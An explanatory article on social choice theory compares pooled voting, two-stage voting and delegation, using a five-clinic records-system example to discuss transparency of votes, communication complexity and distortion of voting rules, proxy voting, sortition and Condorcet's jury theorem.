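# Representative and direct aggregation in collective choice, and the transparency and privacy of what groups submit

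## Two ways to turn many groups' views into one decision

Social choice theory is the study of how people combine their separate views into one decision. Electorates, juries and committees face this problem, as do federations, hospital networks and other bodies whose members already belong to smaller groups. The field began in eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival voting systems. It took its modern form in the twentieth century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Duncan Black and Amartya Sen.

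A body made up of several groups can combine what everybody submits, or it can leave the decision to a smaller set of people who act for the rest. Either way, it must also decide how much of the process to show, and to whom.

### Inputs and rules

An input is whatever a participant submits to a decision: a vote, a ranking, an estimate, or the name of someone to decide in their place. The other definitions here are the standard ones from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. A profile is the full list of inputs, one per participant, and an aggregation rule is a function that assigns a decision to every possible profile. With two options, a vote for the first can be written as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. Majority rule adds up the votes and picks the first option if the sum is positive and the second if it is negative; a sum of zero is a tie. Weighted majority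 rule multiplies each vote by a fixed weight before adding. A "dictatorship", in the technical sense, copies the vote of one fixed individual and ignores the others. Many other rules are possible. With three voters, two options and ties allowed, there are 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 rules in total.

Direct and representative aggregation differ in whose inputs affect the result. Direct aggregation combines all participants' inputs by a fixed rule. Representative aggregation leaves the decision to a reference group, a smaller set of people or groups who act for everyone. Leaving the decision to others is still a way of aggregating, since even a dictatorship counts as an aggregation rule. A reference group with more than one member also needs a rule for settling its own disagreements, so representative aggregation usually includes a small direct aggregation.

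### Five clinics and a records system

Suppose five clinics must buy one shared system for patient records, A or B. Clinic 1 has 21 staff and the other four have 20 each, 101 people in total. The staff of Clinic 1, the specialist clinic, have worked with both systems. If everyone filled in a ballot, the result would be as follows.

| Clinic | Staff | For A | For B | Clinic's winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
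| 1 (specialist) | 21 | 6 | 15 | B |
| 2 | 20 | 11 | 9 | A |
| 3 | 20 | 11 | 9 | A |
| 4 | 20 | 11 | 9 | A |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 | B |
| All | 101 | 44 | 57 | |

If the clinics leave the choice to Clinic 1, whose staff vote 15 to 6 for B, the network buys B and doesn't need to collect the other 80 ballots. If each clinic reports its winner and the network counts the reports, A wins by three clinics to two. If the network pools all 101 ballots, B wins by 57 to 44.

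The specialist clinic and the pooled count agree only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If five of Clinic 1's staff had preferred A instead of B, that clinic would have picked A by 11 to 10, while the pooled count would still have favored B by 52 to 49.

### Between the two: counting group winners

The procedure in which each clinic reports its winner is called two-stage voting. Every group takes part and every person has a ballot, as in direct aggregation, but only five inputs reach the final count, as in representative aggregation. *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting* (Abam, Kareshki and colleagues, 2025) defines the procedure by two rules. An in-group rule picks each group's local winner from its members' preferences alone, and an over-group rule picks the final winner once the local winners are known. The paper's example is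 the US presidential election, in which each state selects a winner and a weighted count of the states decides the national result.

Two-stage voting discards the size of each clinic's margin. The pooled count adds the clinics' margins for A, which are −9, +2, +2, +2 and −10, and gets −13. Two-stage voting replaces each margin with its sign, so it adds −1, +1, +1, +1 and −1, and gets +1. A lead of two votes in Clinic 2 then counts as much as a lead of ten in Clinic 5. Weighting each clinic by its number of staff does not change the result, since A would still win by 60 to 41. Two-stage voting also needs a tie-breaking rule, because a clinic of 20 can split evenly. The pooled count does not need one if all 101 people vote, because 101 is odd.

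Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only aggregation rule that accepts every possible profile, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when voters change their minds in an option's favour. Two-stage voting does not treat all voters alike, because its result depends on where votes are cast as well as how many each option receives. If two supporters of A in Clinic 2 swap ballots with two supporters of B in Clinic 5, the overall count remains 57 to 44, but Clinic 2 now goes to B by 11 to 9, Clinic 5 stays with B, and the network buys B instead of A.

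Whether that is a fault depends on what the groups are. *The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) gives three reasons why decisions pass through groups: a very large number of people may be hard to coordinate, the groups may have roles of their own (as countries do in the European Union), or an established procedure may require it. If the clinics are merely the places where the 101 people work, the case for counting clinics looks weak. It is stronger if each clinic must pay for the system out of its own budget and retrain its own staff.

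In older work, "representative" refers to the layered structure of the count, not to anyone using discretion on behalf of others. *Formal Structure of Majority Decision* (Murakami, 1966) treats simple majority voting as the formal version of direct democracy and extends the analysis to the representative system "in its widest sense". *The Theory of Representative Majority Decision* (Fishburn, 1971) describes such a system as a hierarchy of voting councils. *Some Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Representative Decision on Two Alternatives* (Fine, 1972) calls a rule representative if it repeatedly applies simple majority to the results of earlier majority votes, a definition that the clinics' two-stage vote meets. In *A Mathematical Model for Optimal Decisions in a Representative Democracy* (2018), by contrast, each group chooses a person, ideally its wisest member, and those people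 then vote. Direct democracy is the special case of that model in which every group has one voter. Two-stage voting among the clinics' 101 staff likewise becomes a pooled count if there are 101 groups of one, or if there is one group of 101, and its result can differ from the pooled count only for groupings between those extremes.

### Choosing the reference group

There are four common ways to choose a reference group. Estlund (2012), in *Democracy Counts*, distinguishes election from appointment by who does the authorising. In an election, the whole body authorises someone by voting and can take the authority back. In an appointment, someone the body has already authorised makes the choice. Appointment suits a search for skill, as when the network's managers give the records decision to Clinic 1. Estlund objects to basing political authority on superior wisdom, because reasonable citizens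 need not accept any test of who has it. But that objection concerns moral and political wisdom, and it has much less force against a claim to know records software, which the other clinics can check.

Sortition, the choice of a panel by lot, requires no such test. As Estlund notes, it is hard to say whom a lottery would unfairly favour. But Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, objects that a lottery gives people who would be good at the job no better chance of getting it. Elections can use what voters know about the candidates, but they also bind those who voted for a loser to a representative they did not want. To avoid this, Green-Armytage proposes that each person may vote on an issue directly or pass the vote to a proxy of their own choosing, with a different proxy for each issue if they wish. This is the idea behind liquid democracy. A nurse in Clinic 2 could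 name a colleague in Clinic 1 for the records decision and vote in person on the holiday rota.

None of these methods determines how large the reference group should be. Estlund points out that the usual practical argument for representation, that millions of people cannot run a legislature, does not explain why there should be several hundred representatives instead of one. He regards this as an open challenge to democratic theory and is not recommending one-person rule. The clinics face a small version of this challenge. If 80 people can let 21 decide for them, someone may fairly ask why the 21 should not let their head of data decide.

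### Delegates and trustees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes two ways a representative can act. Delegates follow the expressed preferences of the people they represent, while trustees follow their own understanding of what is best.

The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave on 3 November 1774, just after the city had elected him to the House of Commons. His fellow member, Henry Cruger, had spoken in favour of binding instructions from voters. Burke agreed that voters' wishes should carry great weight with a member, and he conceded that if government were a question of will, the voters' will ought to prevail. But he held that government and legislation are "matters of reason and judgement, and not of inclination". He argued that instructions put the conclusion before the discussion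 and leave the decision with people who may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. Burke acted on this view in office, notably over trade with Ireland. This caused so much discontent that he could not have won Bristol again in 1780, and he withdrew from the poll.

In the clinic example, representatives can produce a different result from the vote count they stand in for only if they are trustees rather than delegates. Suppose each clinic sends one person to a meeting. If all five are delegates bound by their own clinic's majority, A wins by three to two, as in two-stage voting. If Clinic 1 alone decides but must follow the majority of all 101 staff, the result is the same as the pooled count. But if Clinic 3 sent a trustee who learned at the meeting that A loses data during power cuts, that trustee could switch and give the decision to B, while a delegate would still have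 to vote for A.

Hanna Pitkin, the political theorist whose 1967 book still shapes the subject, thought that the two demands conflict and that theorists should not try to eliminate the conflict. She would judge representatives by the reasons they give when they go against the wishes of those they represent. This works only if representatives tell somebody their reasons.

### Right answers and reconciled preferences

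Burke's argument depends on what kind of question is being decided, and social choice theorists make much the same distinction. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting. On the first, voters want different things, and voting is meant to find a compromise that serves their combined welfare. On the second, some options are better than others regardless of what anyone prefers, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which is better. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe a parallel split between procedural democrats, who think an outcome is right because the right procedure produced it, and epistemic democrats, who think there is a best outcome independent of any procedure.

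The question of which system loses fewer records has a correct answer, so the clinics could vote 57 to 44 and later find out that the 57 were wrong. But if they vote on which screen layout people prefer to work with, the answer depends only on those preferences, and the only error they could later find is a miscount.

If there is a correct answer, the other clinics have reason to defer to Clinic 1 when it is more likely to find that answer than they would be together. Whether a few experts beat a crowd is a matter of evidence and arithmetic. If there are only preferences to reconcile, Clinic 1's experience gives it no special knowledge of what people in Clinic 4 like. Deferring to it might still save time, or do little harm if its staff have much the same tastes as everyone else, but its expertise would not be a reason to defer. List and Goodin observe that practically all democrats, of either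 kind, recommend majority voting when there are two options, and that their recommendations diverge only with three or more.

Most real decisions mix the two kinds. Green-Armytage's model separates a person's underlying position on an issue from the error they make in turning it into a vote. On tax reform, for example, someone may know how they would trade equality against total wealth but have little idea which bill comes closest to that balance. They do best to defer to someone who shares their values and knows more about the bills. An expert with different values may be a poor substitute. A receptionist who cares most about short queues should therefore want to know what Clinic 1's staff care about, as well as how much they know.

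### What a group can publish, and to whom

"Transparency" can refer to at least four things: the rule, the inputs, the totals and the reasons. For the clinics, the rule includes the tie-break for a clinic that splits 10 to 10. The inputs are the 101 ballots, with or without names, plus the five reported winners under two-stage voting. The totals may be one figure for the network or one for each clinic. The reasons are whatever explanation the deciders give.

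The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, publishes its voting rule and the reasons for its decisions but keeps individual votes private. The ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014, updated January 2026) explains how votes rotate on a council of six board members and 21 national governors. The US Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the central banks of Sweden and Mexico disclose individual votes, according to Central Banking's *Should the ECB disclose governing council members' votes?* The ECB also does not publish the vote split after its decisions, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB governors fear political pressure over Fed style dot plot* (2024). Its published accounts of meetings give reasons, but they name no one and are often vague about how many people held a given view.

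De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) distinguish "transparency in rationale", where decision-makers meet in private and justify the result afterwards, from "fishbowl transparency", where outsiders can watch the whole process. They found that carefully justifying a decision afterwards can by itself make people significantly more willing to accept it.

Who sees the information is a separate choice. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, lists the ECB's channels as press conferences, the written accounts, and hearings and letters for the European Parliament. A clinic might show its count to its own staff but keep it from the other clinics or the companies selling A and B. Timing matters too, since a figure that would cause trouble during negotiations may be harmless a year later.

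A group's input can be sensitive even when secret ballots protect its members. If the network announces that Clinic 5 voted 15 to 5 against A, A's vendor knows where to apply pressure, and managers who favoured A may hold the result against the clinic. The ECB's governors have a similar worry about the "dot plot", a chart on which each unnamed dot shows one official's interest-rate forecast. The Cyprus Mail reports that they expect politicians would try to work out which dot belonged to their own country's governor and press that person to follow national goals. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, considers this risk much higher at the ECB than at the Federal Reserve, because national governors are purely national appointees and hold most of the council's votes. The Associated Press reported that Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, called for a written account of its meetings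 but wanted names left out for this reason.

Leaving out names may not keep votes private. Officials who spoke to MNI, a financial news service, discussed publishing the number of votes for and against each decision without saying who cast them. One objected that the media would eventually work out who had voted which way.

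## What each method has to learn from participants

The five clinics could choose between A and B with 101 ballots, with Clinic 1's 21 ballots, or with five reported names, but these counts leave out some of what each method has to learn. Suppose the network must also settle forty yes/no questions about the new system, such as whether receptionists may edit a record. A pooled count needs 101 answers to each question, or 4,040 in all, many from people who have never thought about the matter. Deferring to Clinic 1 reduces this to 840 answers, but the other clinics need some reason to believe that its staff know the subject or want the same things as everyone else. Two-stage voting sends the network only five answers per question, but all 101 staff still have to vote on every question.

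### The list behind a lottery

A lottery requires no judgement about who is competent, but it needs a complete list of the people who could be picked. For the clinics, a payroll is enough. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) explains that the list can be a serious obstacle for a whole country. The Nordic countries have central population registers, but the UK and the US don't, so organisers there write to random households from postal lists. These lists under-represent rural areas and households that don't speak English, among others.

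Each German municipality keeps its own register of residents, so the organisers of a citizens' assembly (a panel of randomly selected residents who advise on policy) must ask each municipality for access. For an assembly on nutrition, the organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to residents of no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident of the country the same chance of an invitation. Many municipalities are reluctant to let anyone sample more than about 10% of their residents, and the smallest has nine. Organisers had been relaxing the limits on the number of letters and municipalities. Gölz and colleagues designed selection methods that meet all these requirements at once.

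Most people invited by letter to join a citizens' assembly never reply. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, sent 30,000 letters, got 1,727 volunteers and seated 110 of them, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that volunteers are typically very unlike the population, so organisers fill the panel using quotas on personal features. They therefore have to ask volunteers for these features as well as their names, and a volunteer may misstate the features to improve the odds of selection.

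### The size of an input

The standard unit for comparing inputs is the bit, the answer to one yes/no question. An input that can take K forms carries log<sub>2</sub>(K) bits. A first choice among m options can take m forms, while a full ranking can take m! forms, the number of ways to order the options.

| Input | Possible forms | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on one yes/no question | 2 | 1 |
| First choice among ten options | 10 | 3.3 |
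| Name of a delegate among 100 colleagues | 100 | 6.6 |
| Approval or rejection of each of ten options | 2<sup>10</sup> | 10 |
| Full ranking of ten options | 10! | 21.8 |

Measured in bits, a nurse who names a delegate for a single yes/no question sends more than one who votes on it directly. Delegation saves bits only when there are at least seven such questions. Bits measure the length of the message but not the work of deciding what to send, so a one-bit answer on data retention may still take an evening's reading.

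### How much a voting rule needs

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, worked out how many bits voters must send to determine the winner under a given rule. A rule's communication complexity is the number of bits sent in the worst case, using the series of questions that needs the fewest. It counts only what voters send, since a computer can handle the rest. Conitzer and Sandholm ordered eleven rules by this measure and found matching upper and lower bounds for nine of them.

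With n voters and m options, voting rules fall into three broad classes by how much information voters must send. Plurality, where the option with the most first choices wins, and plurality followed by a runoff both require on the order of n log m bits. Bucklin voting, which counts first choices, then adds second choices, and so on until some option has a majority, requires on the order of nm bits. The most demanding rules require on the order of nm log m bits, so in the worst case voters must send their entire rankings. These include the Borda count, which awards points by rank, and Copeland's rule, which compares every pair of options.

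Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to each voter's next choice. In Conitzer and Sandholm's method, all voters report a first choice, and after each elimination only those who lost their option name another. When k options remain, at most n/k of the n voters support the weakest, so no more than that need to answer again. With ten options, this takes at most about 6.2 bits per voter on average, compared with 21.8 for a full ranking.

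For large m the total is on the order of n(log m)² bits, and for two decades nobody knew whether a better method existed. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, proved that no method improves on that order. They built a large collection of profiles that all have the same winner, but where swapping ballots between any two profiles can change the winner. If voters sent identical messages under two of those profiles, they would also send them under the mixed profile, and the count would give the wrong winner. Each profile therefore needs its own set of messages, so the size of the collection determines a minimum number of bits. The requirement falls to n log m if the options lie on a line, such as from left to right, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite in either direction.

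The saving requires repeated questions, and De Panafieu and colleagues warn that too much interaction may make voters give up or answer carelessly. Truncated ballots, on which people rank only their top few options, avoid the extra rounds but may miss the true winner.

### Trading bits for quality

Voters can submit less information if the aim is a reasonably good outcome rather than the exact winner under a particular rule. Researchers measure the loss by distortion, which is how many times worse the outcome can be than the best one for the group overall. One approach places voters and options at points in an unknown space and treats an option as worse for a voter the farther away it is. In this model, no deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) can guarantee a distortion below 3.

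The Plurality Veto rule achieves a distortion of 3 with two names from each voter. Each option starts with a score equal to its number of first choices. Voters then take turns subtracting one point from the option they like least among those with points left, and the last option to reach zero wins. With ten options, the two names take about 6.6 bits per voter. But each voter must know which options still have points before choosing one to veto, so the clinics would need roughly a hundred rounds.

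*Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) shortens the process by grouping voters with the same favourite and running small elections level by level up a tree. The method guarantees distortion of at most 2r − 1 in r rounds. With two rounds the guarantee stays at 3, but each voter may have to rank every option that anyone put first. A third round shortens the rankings but weakens the guarantee to 5. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) achieves distortion of about 4.24 in two rounds, a poll of first choices followed by an approval vote, and each voter makes on the order of m comparisons.

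Chen and colleagues also proved that, even with two options and unlimited rounds, a deterministic procedure with distortion at most α needs on the order of n/α bits in total. An appointed group of fixed size therefore cannot keep distortion bounded as the population grows, unless there is evidence beyond the inputs that its members' tastes match everyone else's. The limit does not apply to a lottery, which uses chance.

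*Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) drops the strong assumption of distances. It assumes only that each voter divides one unit of value among the options, in any way, which makes the worst cases much worse. It also treats the ballot as something to design. With m options and ballots that list only a first choice, the best distortion a deterministic count can achieve is on the order of m². Full rankings take many more bits, yet the best achievable distortion is still of that order. A ranking does not reveal whether a voter's favourite is worth nearly everything to them or barely more than the runner-up.

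Adding one bit about strength of preference to a voter's favourite reduces distortion more than adding the rest of their ranking. With m options, if each voter names a favourite and reports whether it accounts for more than 1/√m of their total value (about 32% with ten options), distortion falls to the order of m√m. If voters place every option in one of roughly log m value bands, distortion stays below a constant however many options there are. With a thousand options, eleven bands take about 3,460 bits per voter, while a full ranking takes about 8,530 and still leaves distortion of at least the order of √m, even under a randomized voting rule. With ten options, the two ballots are about the same length.

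In *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (2020), Mandal, Shah and Woodruff found almost exactly how many bits each voter must send to achieve a given distortion d. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, an election with m candidates requires about m/d bits per voter if the question is fixed in advance, so halving the distortion doubles the length of the ballot. If the organisers pick the question at random and put it to everyone, about m/d³ bits are enough. Electing a committee of k members takes only 1/k as many bits in either case, provided that each voter cares only about their favourite member. This favours large reference groups, though many voters also care who the other members are.

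### Asking some people about some issues

All these results assume that every voter gives some input on the decision being made. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) drops that assumption for populations with too many people and issues to ask everyone about everything. Its model draws an issue at random, with important issues more likely to be drawn, and then records a random person's preference on it. After many draws, a mechanism chooses an answer to every issue, including those never drawn. Because some answers are incompatible, the mechanism can choose only from a set of permitted combinations of answers.

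For yes/no issues, the value of a package is the average share of the population that agrees with its answers, weighted by the issues' importance. The danger is overfitting, the choice of a package that happens to suit the sample but not the population. Qiu uses a standard result from statistical learning theory to bound it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every permissible package's score in the sample lies within ε of its true score if the number of draws is at least

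(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the set of packages, the largest number of issues on which the packages offer every possible combination of answers. If the clinics can settle their forty questions independently, V is 40. If two vendors each offer a fixed bundle of answers, V is 1, because the network can have either answer to one disputed question but cannot combine answers freely on two. The first case needs more than forty times as many draws. The size of the population does not appear in the formula at all, and halving the permitted error ε at least quadruples the sample.

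Majority vote in this model means choosing the package that agrees with the most sampled answers. The chosen package's true score is within 2ε of the best available. One ε allows for the sample overstating the winner's score, and the other for it understating a better package's score. Issues with more than two outcomes need a scoring rule instead. Without any knowledge of how issues are connected, the sample must grow roughly in proportion to the number of issues.

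Sampling more preferences does not remove every difficulty. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only people's views of that pair, and avoid a dictator. Qiu proves two versions of the theorem for sampled preferences. In both, the conditions need only hold with probability approaching one as the sample grows, and dictatorship is impossible because the samples are anonymous. Qiu adds a convergence condition, which requires the mechanism to settle on an order for two outcomes unless the population is evenly divided.

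By the weak theorem, no mechanism can meet the unanimity, independence and convergence conditions together when an issue has at least three outcomes and every combination of rankings is permissible. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal, unanimous blocs, so that each bloc corresponds to one voter in Arrow's original theorem.

The strong theorem allows for constraints between issues. Qiu calls the order "x above y" privileged if, in any permissible package with y above x, swapping the two gives another permissible package. For example, a jury might rank acquittal, community service and prison for several defendants, one of whom stole $5,000 and another $50,000. If fairness forbids treating the defendant who stole less more harshly, the jury can always move that defendant's ranking towards leniency, but not always towards severity. A third defendant, accused of an unrelated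 fraud, faces no such constraint, so the jury can swap any two outcomes in either direction. The privileged orders for that defendant can therefore form a circle through all three outcomes. If even one issue has such a circle, the conditions are incompatible. If none does, some sets of packages allow a mechanism that meets all the conditions, but Qiu leaves open whether every such set does.

Qiu's listed applications are juries, legislatures, corporate boards and the training of language models on human preferences. The sampling result fits a survey better than a parliament. Voters do not elect members at random, and the same few hundred members vote on every question, so their votes are not independent draws from the population. Qiu leaves for later work whether people have reason to answer honestly.

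### Proxies for incomplete ballots

When the list of issues is long, people can also answer the few they know about and find someone to fill in the rest. Project Catalyst, which allocates funds for the Cardano blockchain, routinely receives over a thousand proposals in a round. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2024) models such cases. Each voter would approve or reject every proposal if they studied it, but has studied only some. Proxies advertise a complete ballot. A voter delegates to a proxy who agrees with them on a large enough share of the proposals they have studied, and votes directly if there is no such proxy. The proposal with the most approvals wins.

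The model's assumptions deliberately favor the proxies. The proxies know every voter's full preferences, including those the voters haven't worked out, and they coordinate to elect the proposal with the most underlying support. Even so, a single proxy can fail badly if voters require more than 50% agreement. Suppose all n voters would approve proposal Z but nobody has studied it. The voters come in pairs, and each pair knows the same two proposals. One member approves both and the other approves only the first. A proxy must match a voter on both proposals to attract them, so it can attract at most one member of each pair. The other member still votes directly for the first proposal, which finishes one vote ahead of Z even though only two of the n voters support it.

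When voters delegate to a proxy who agrees with them on at least half of the proposals they know, two proxies can always elect the best proposal. If no voter has studied that proposal, one proxy can approve everything and the other can approve only that proposal. Every voter then agrees with at least one proxy often enough to delegate, so the best proposal gets every vote. With one proxy, the winner has at least a third of the best proposal's support if all voters know the same proposals. In that case, no choice of ballot can guarantee that the best proposal has less than 1.6 times the winner's support, and finding the best ballot is computationally hard.

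The experiments used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and estimated each user's missing opinions from their ratings of similar films. Proxies attracted more voters, and elected better films, when voters knew fewer films or required less agreement with a proxy. Direct voting already did well on the estimated preferences, so Amanatidis and colleagues created a harder case by adding a film that everyone would approve but no one had reviewed. The results therefore show what proxies can do when voters overlook a popular option, but not how often that happens.

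### Knowing people instead of issues

Representation usually requires less information and fewer hours of reading from the ordinary participant than direct voting does. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, gives reasons to doubt that it requires less information in total. He studies online organisations whose members vote with tradable tokens, and distinguishes the ability to pick the right option from "delegative competence", the ability to pass on votes in a way that improves the group's decision.

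The second ability requires a lot of information. Suppose everybody wants the correct answer and judges independently, and all members but one have finished delegating. To be sure that passing on a vote won't make the group's decision worse, the last member generally needs to know who will vote, how many votes each of them carries, and how much weight each person's judgement deserves. If two delegates instead rely on the same source, the member must know that too, because the right division of votes changes when one of them is absent. Where delegates can pass votes on again, members also have to judge how well other people judge other people. Strnad concludes that members can reach the same ideal weights with much less information by declining to use some of their own votes.

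Few real voters will attempt this calculation, and a rough idea of who is sensible may be good enough, but checking that idea is harder than forming it. A ballot about preferences needs little verification, because a receptionist in Clinic 4 knows best what they want. The belief that Clinic 1's staff understand records software can be wrong, though past purchases offer some evidence. Whether those staff share the receptionist's concern for short queues is harder to establish, and agreement on a few familiar questions is weak evidence about the rest. The proxy who approves everything attracts voters without resembling them, and a vendor could advertise the same ballot to collect votes for a poor product that nobody had studied. A lottery avoids most of these problems, since staff can check a payroll for missing names far more easily than a colleague's judgement.

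## Whether a large crowd or a few experts find the right answer

Suppose one of the two records systems will lose fewer records, and the clinics want to pick that one. How often they succeed depends on competence, the probability that a participant picks the correct option. Clinic 1's staff may be more competent than their colleagues, but there are only 21 of them, and a large group can be right far more often than any of its members.

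### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet worked out in 1785 how a majority's accuracy depends on its size. His theorem, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), covers a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that all voters have the same competence p, that p is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

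P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>, added up from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. Under the theorem's assumptions, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1.

| Voters | Competence of each | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 84% |
| 101 | 51% | 58% |
| 101 | 55% | 84% |
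| 101 | 60% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 51% | 74% |

All 101 staff at 55% competence therefore do as well as five experts at 70%. This result depends heavily on the staff's exact competence, which few organisations know to within five points. At 60%, the staff as a group are wrong only one time in fifty, and at 51% they do little better than a coin toss.

To see why larger groups do better, suppose two people join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only when the existing members' vote is decided by one. They correct a wrong decision if the correct side was behind and both newcomers are right, and they spoil a right decision if the correct side was ahead and both are wrong. Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021) build their proofs on this comparison in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*. If each existing member is right with probability p, the newcomers help when the product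 of their odds of being right is greater than p/(1 − p), the odds for one existing member. When p is above 1/2, newcomers as competent as the existing members always meet this condition, because odds above 1 grow when squared.

Adding weaker members may make a panel less accurate. If each of five experts is right 70% of the time, two newcomers of equal competence help only if each is right more than about 60% of the time. Adding two colleagues at 55% lowers the panel's accuracy from 84% to 81%. Yet adding all 96 other staff at 55% raises it to about 88%, because a group that large is quite accurate on its own. A trial with a slightly larger panel would therefore be a poor guide to the value of asking everyone.

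A group's accuracy can also fall permanently as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases in which each new voter is better than a coin toss, but by so little that the group's accuracy sinks towards 50%. This cannot happen if each larger panel is a fresh random draw from one pool of voters who are all better than a coin toss, because the panel's average quality then does not depend on its size. This is a point in favour of sortition, the selection of decision-makers by lot.

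List and Goodin showed that, with more than two options, a very large crowd finds the correct one if each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single option, even if that probability is below half. With three records systems, it would be enough for each voter to have a 40% chance of choosing the correct system and a 30% chance of choosing each of the others.

### Errors that people share

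The weakest assumption of Condorcet's jury theorem is that people vote independently. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but the same salesman can still mislead all of them. Shared evidence, shared training and even a hot room can also make people right or wrong together.

Suppose that all the staff watch the same demonstration of A and B. With probability 5/8 it gives a fair picture, and each viewer has a 70% chance of being right. Otherwise it misleads, and each has a 30% chance. Each person is still right 55% of the time overall, but the majority of all 101 is right only about 62.5% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if they judged independently. The majority is almost always wrong when the demonstration misleads, so asking 10,000 people who had watched it would not help.

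Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that this problem undermines the usual versions of the theorem. Voters may be independent once the evidence is fixed, but then they will not be competent in every case, because some evidence misleads nearly everyone. Averaged over all cases, they look competent again, but their errors are no longer independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the competence assumption with a weaker one, that competence is at least as likely to be a given distance above one half as the same distance below. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

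An opinion leader has a similar effect. Suppose the leader speaks first and each other voter copies that opinion with probability r. When the leader is wrong, another voter is right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly, which has probability (1 − r)p. A very large crowd overrules a mistaken leader only if this probability exceeds one half, so r must be below 1 − 1/(2p). If p is 55%, the limit is about 9%. If voters copy more often than that, a very large crowd is right only as often as its leader.

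Shared evidence also limits what experts gain from voting together. If the five experts, each right 70% of the time, all rely on the same published review and always agree, their majority is also right 70% of the time. Discussion creates shared evidence too, but Dietrich and Spiekermann do not conclude that groups should avoid it. It can correct a misunderstanding or reveal a fact that only one person knew, and so make everyone more competent on the case at hand.

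### How much weight an expert deserves

Choosing between the crowd and the experts wastes information if the network can weight their votes. Nitzan and Paroush in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman in 1984, studied which voting rule is most likely to be right when competence differs. If errors are independent and both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the best rule gives each voter a weight of

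log(p/(1 − p))

and picks the option with the greater total weight. A vote for A from someone with competence p multiplies the odds that A is correct by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by that voter's p/(1 − p). Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. Someone at 50% gets no weight, and someone at 40% gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other option. If everyone is equally competent, the rule reduces to simple majority.

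Suppose that Clinic 1's head of data is right 90% of the time and the other 100 staff are each right 55% of the time. Their weights are about 2.2 and 0.2, so the head of data should have about eleven votes for every one vote a colleague has.

| Rule | Right |
|---|---|
| One vote each | 86% |
| Head of data decides alone | 90% |
| Head of data has eleven votes | 93% |

Full deference is the special case in which one person's weight exceeds everyone else's combined. In a group of three with competences of 90%, 60% and 60%, the first person's odds of being right are 9 to 1, while the other two have combined odds of only 2.25 to 1. The best rule is to follow the first person, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote. But to outweigh 100 independent colleagues who are each right 55% of the time, the head of data would need odds of more than 500 million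 to 1. Deferring to one person in a large group is therefore almost never the best rule, though in this example it lowers accuracy by only three percentage points.

The same calculation applies to Clinic 1 as a whole. If its staff have a competence of about 65% and the other 80 staff have a competence of 55%, leaving the decision to Clinic 1 is as accurate as pooling all the ballots. Either method is then right about 92% of the time. Giving each member of Clinic 1 three votes raises this to about 95%.

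### Electing the most competent member

Large groups can also use expertise by dividing into small groups that each choose a representative. *A Mathematical Model for Optimal Decisions in a Representative Democracy*, by Malik Magdon-Ismail and Lirong Xia, gives an example in which voters' chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 99%. The average is 49.5%, just below one half, so by Condorcet's result, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority vote among 100,000 such voters is right less than once in a thousand decisions.

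If the voters split into groups of five, about the size of a household, and each group sends its most competent member to vote, these representatives have an average competence of 82.5%. A majority vote among 20,000 of them is practically certain to be right. Even groups of two would be enough, since the better member of each pair has an average competence of 66%.

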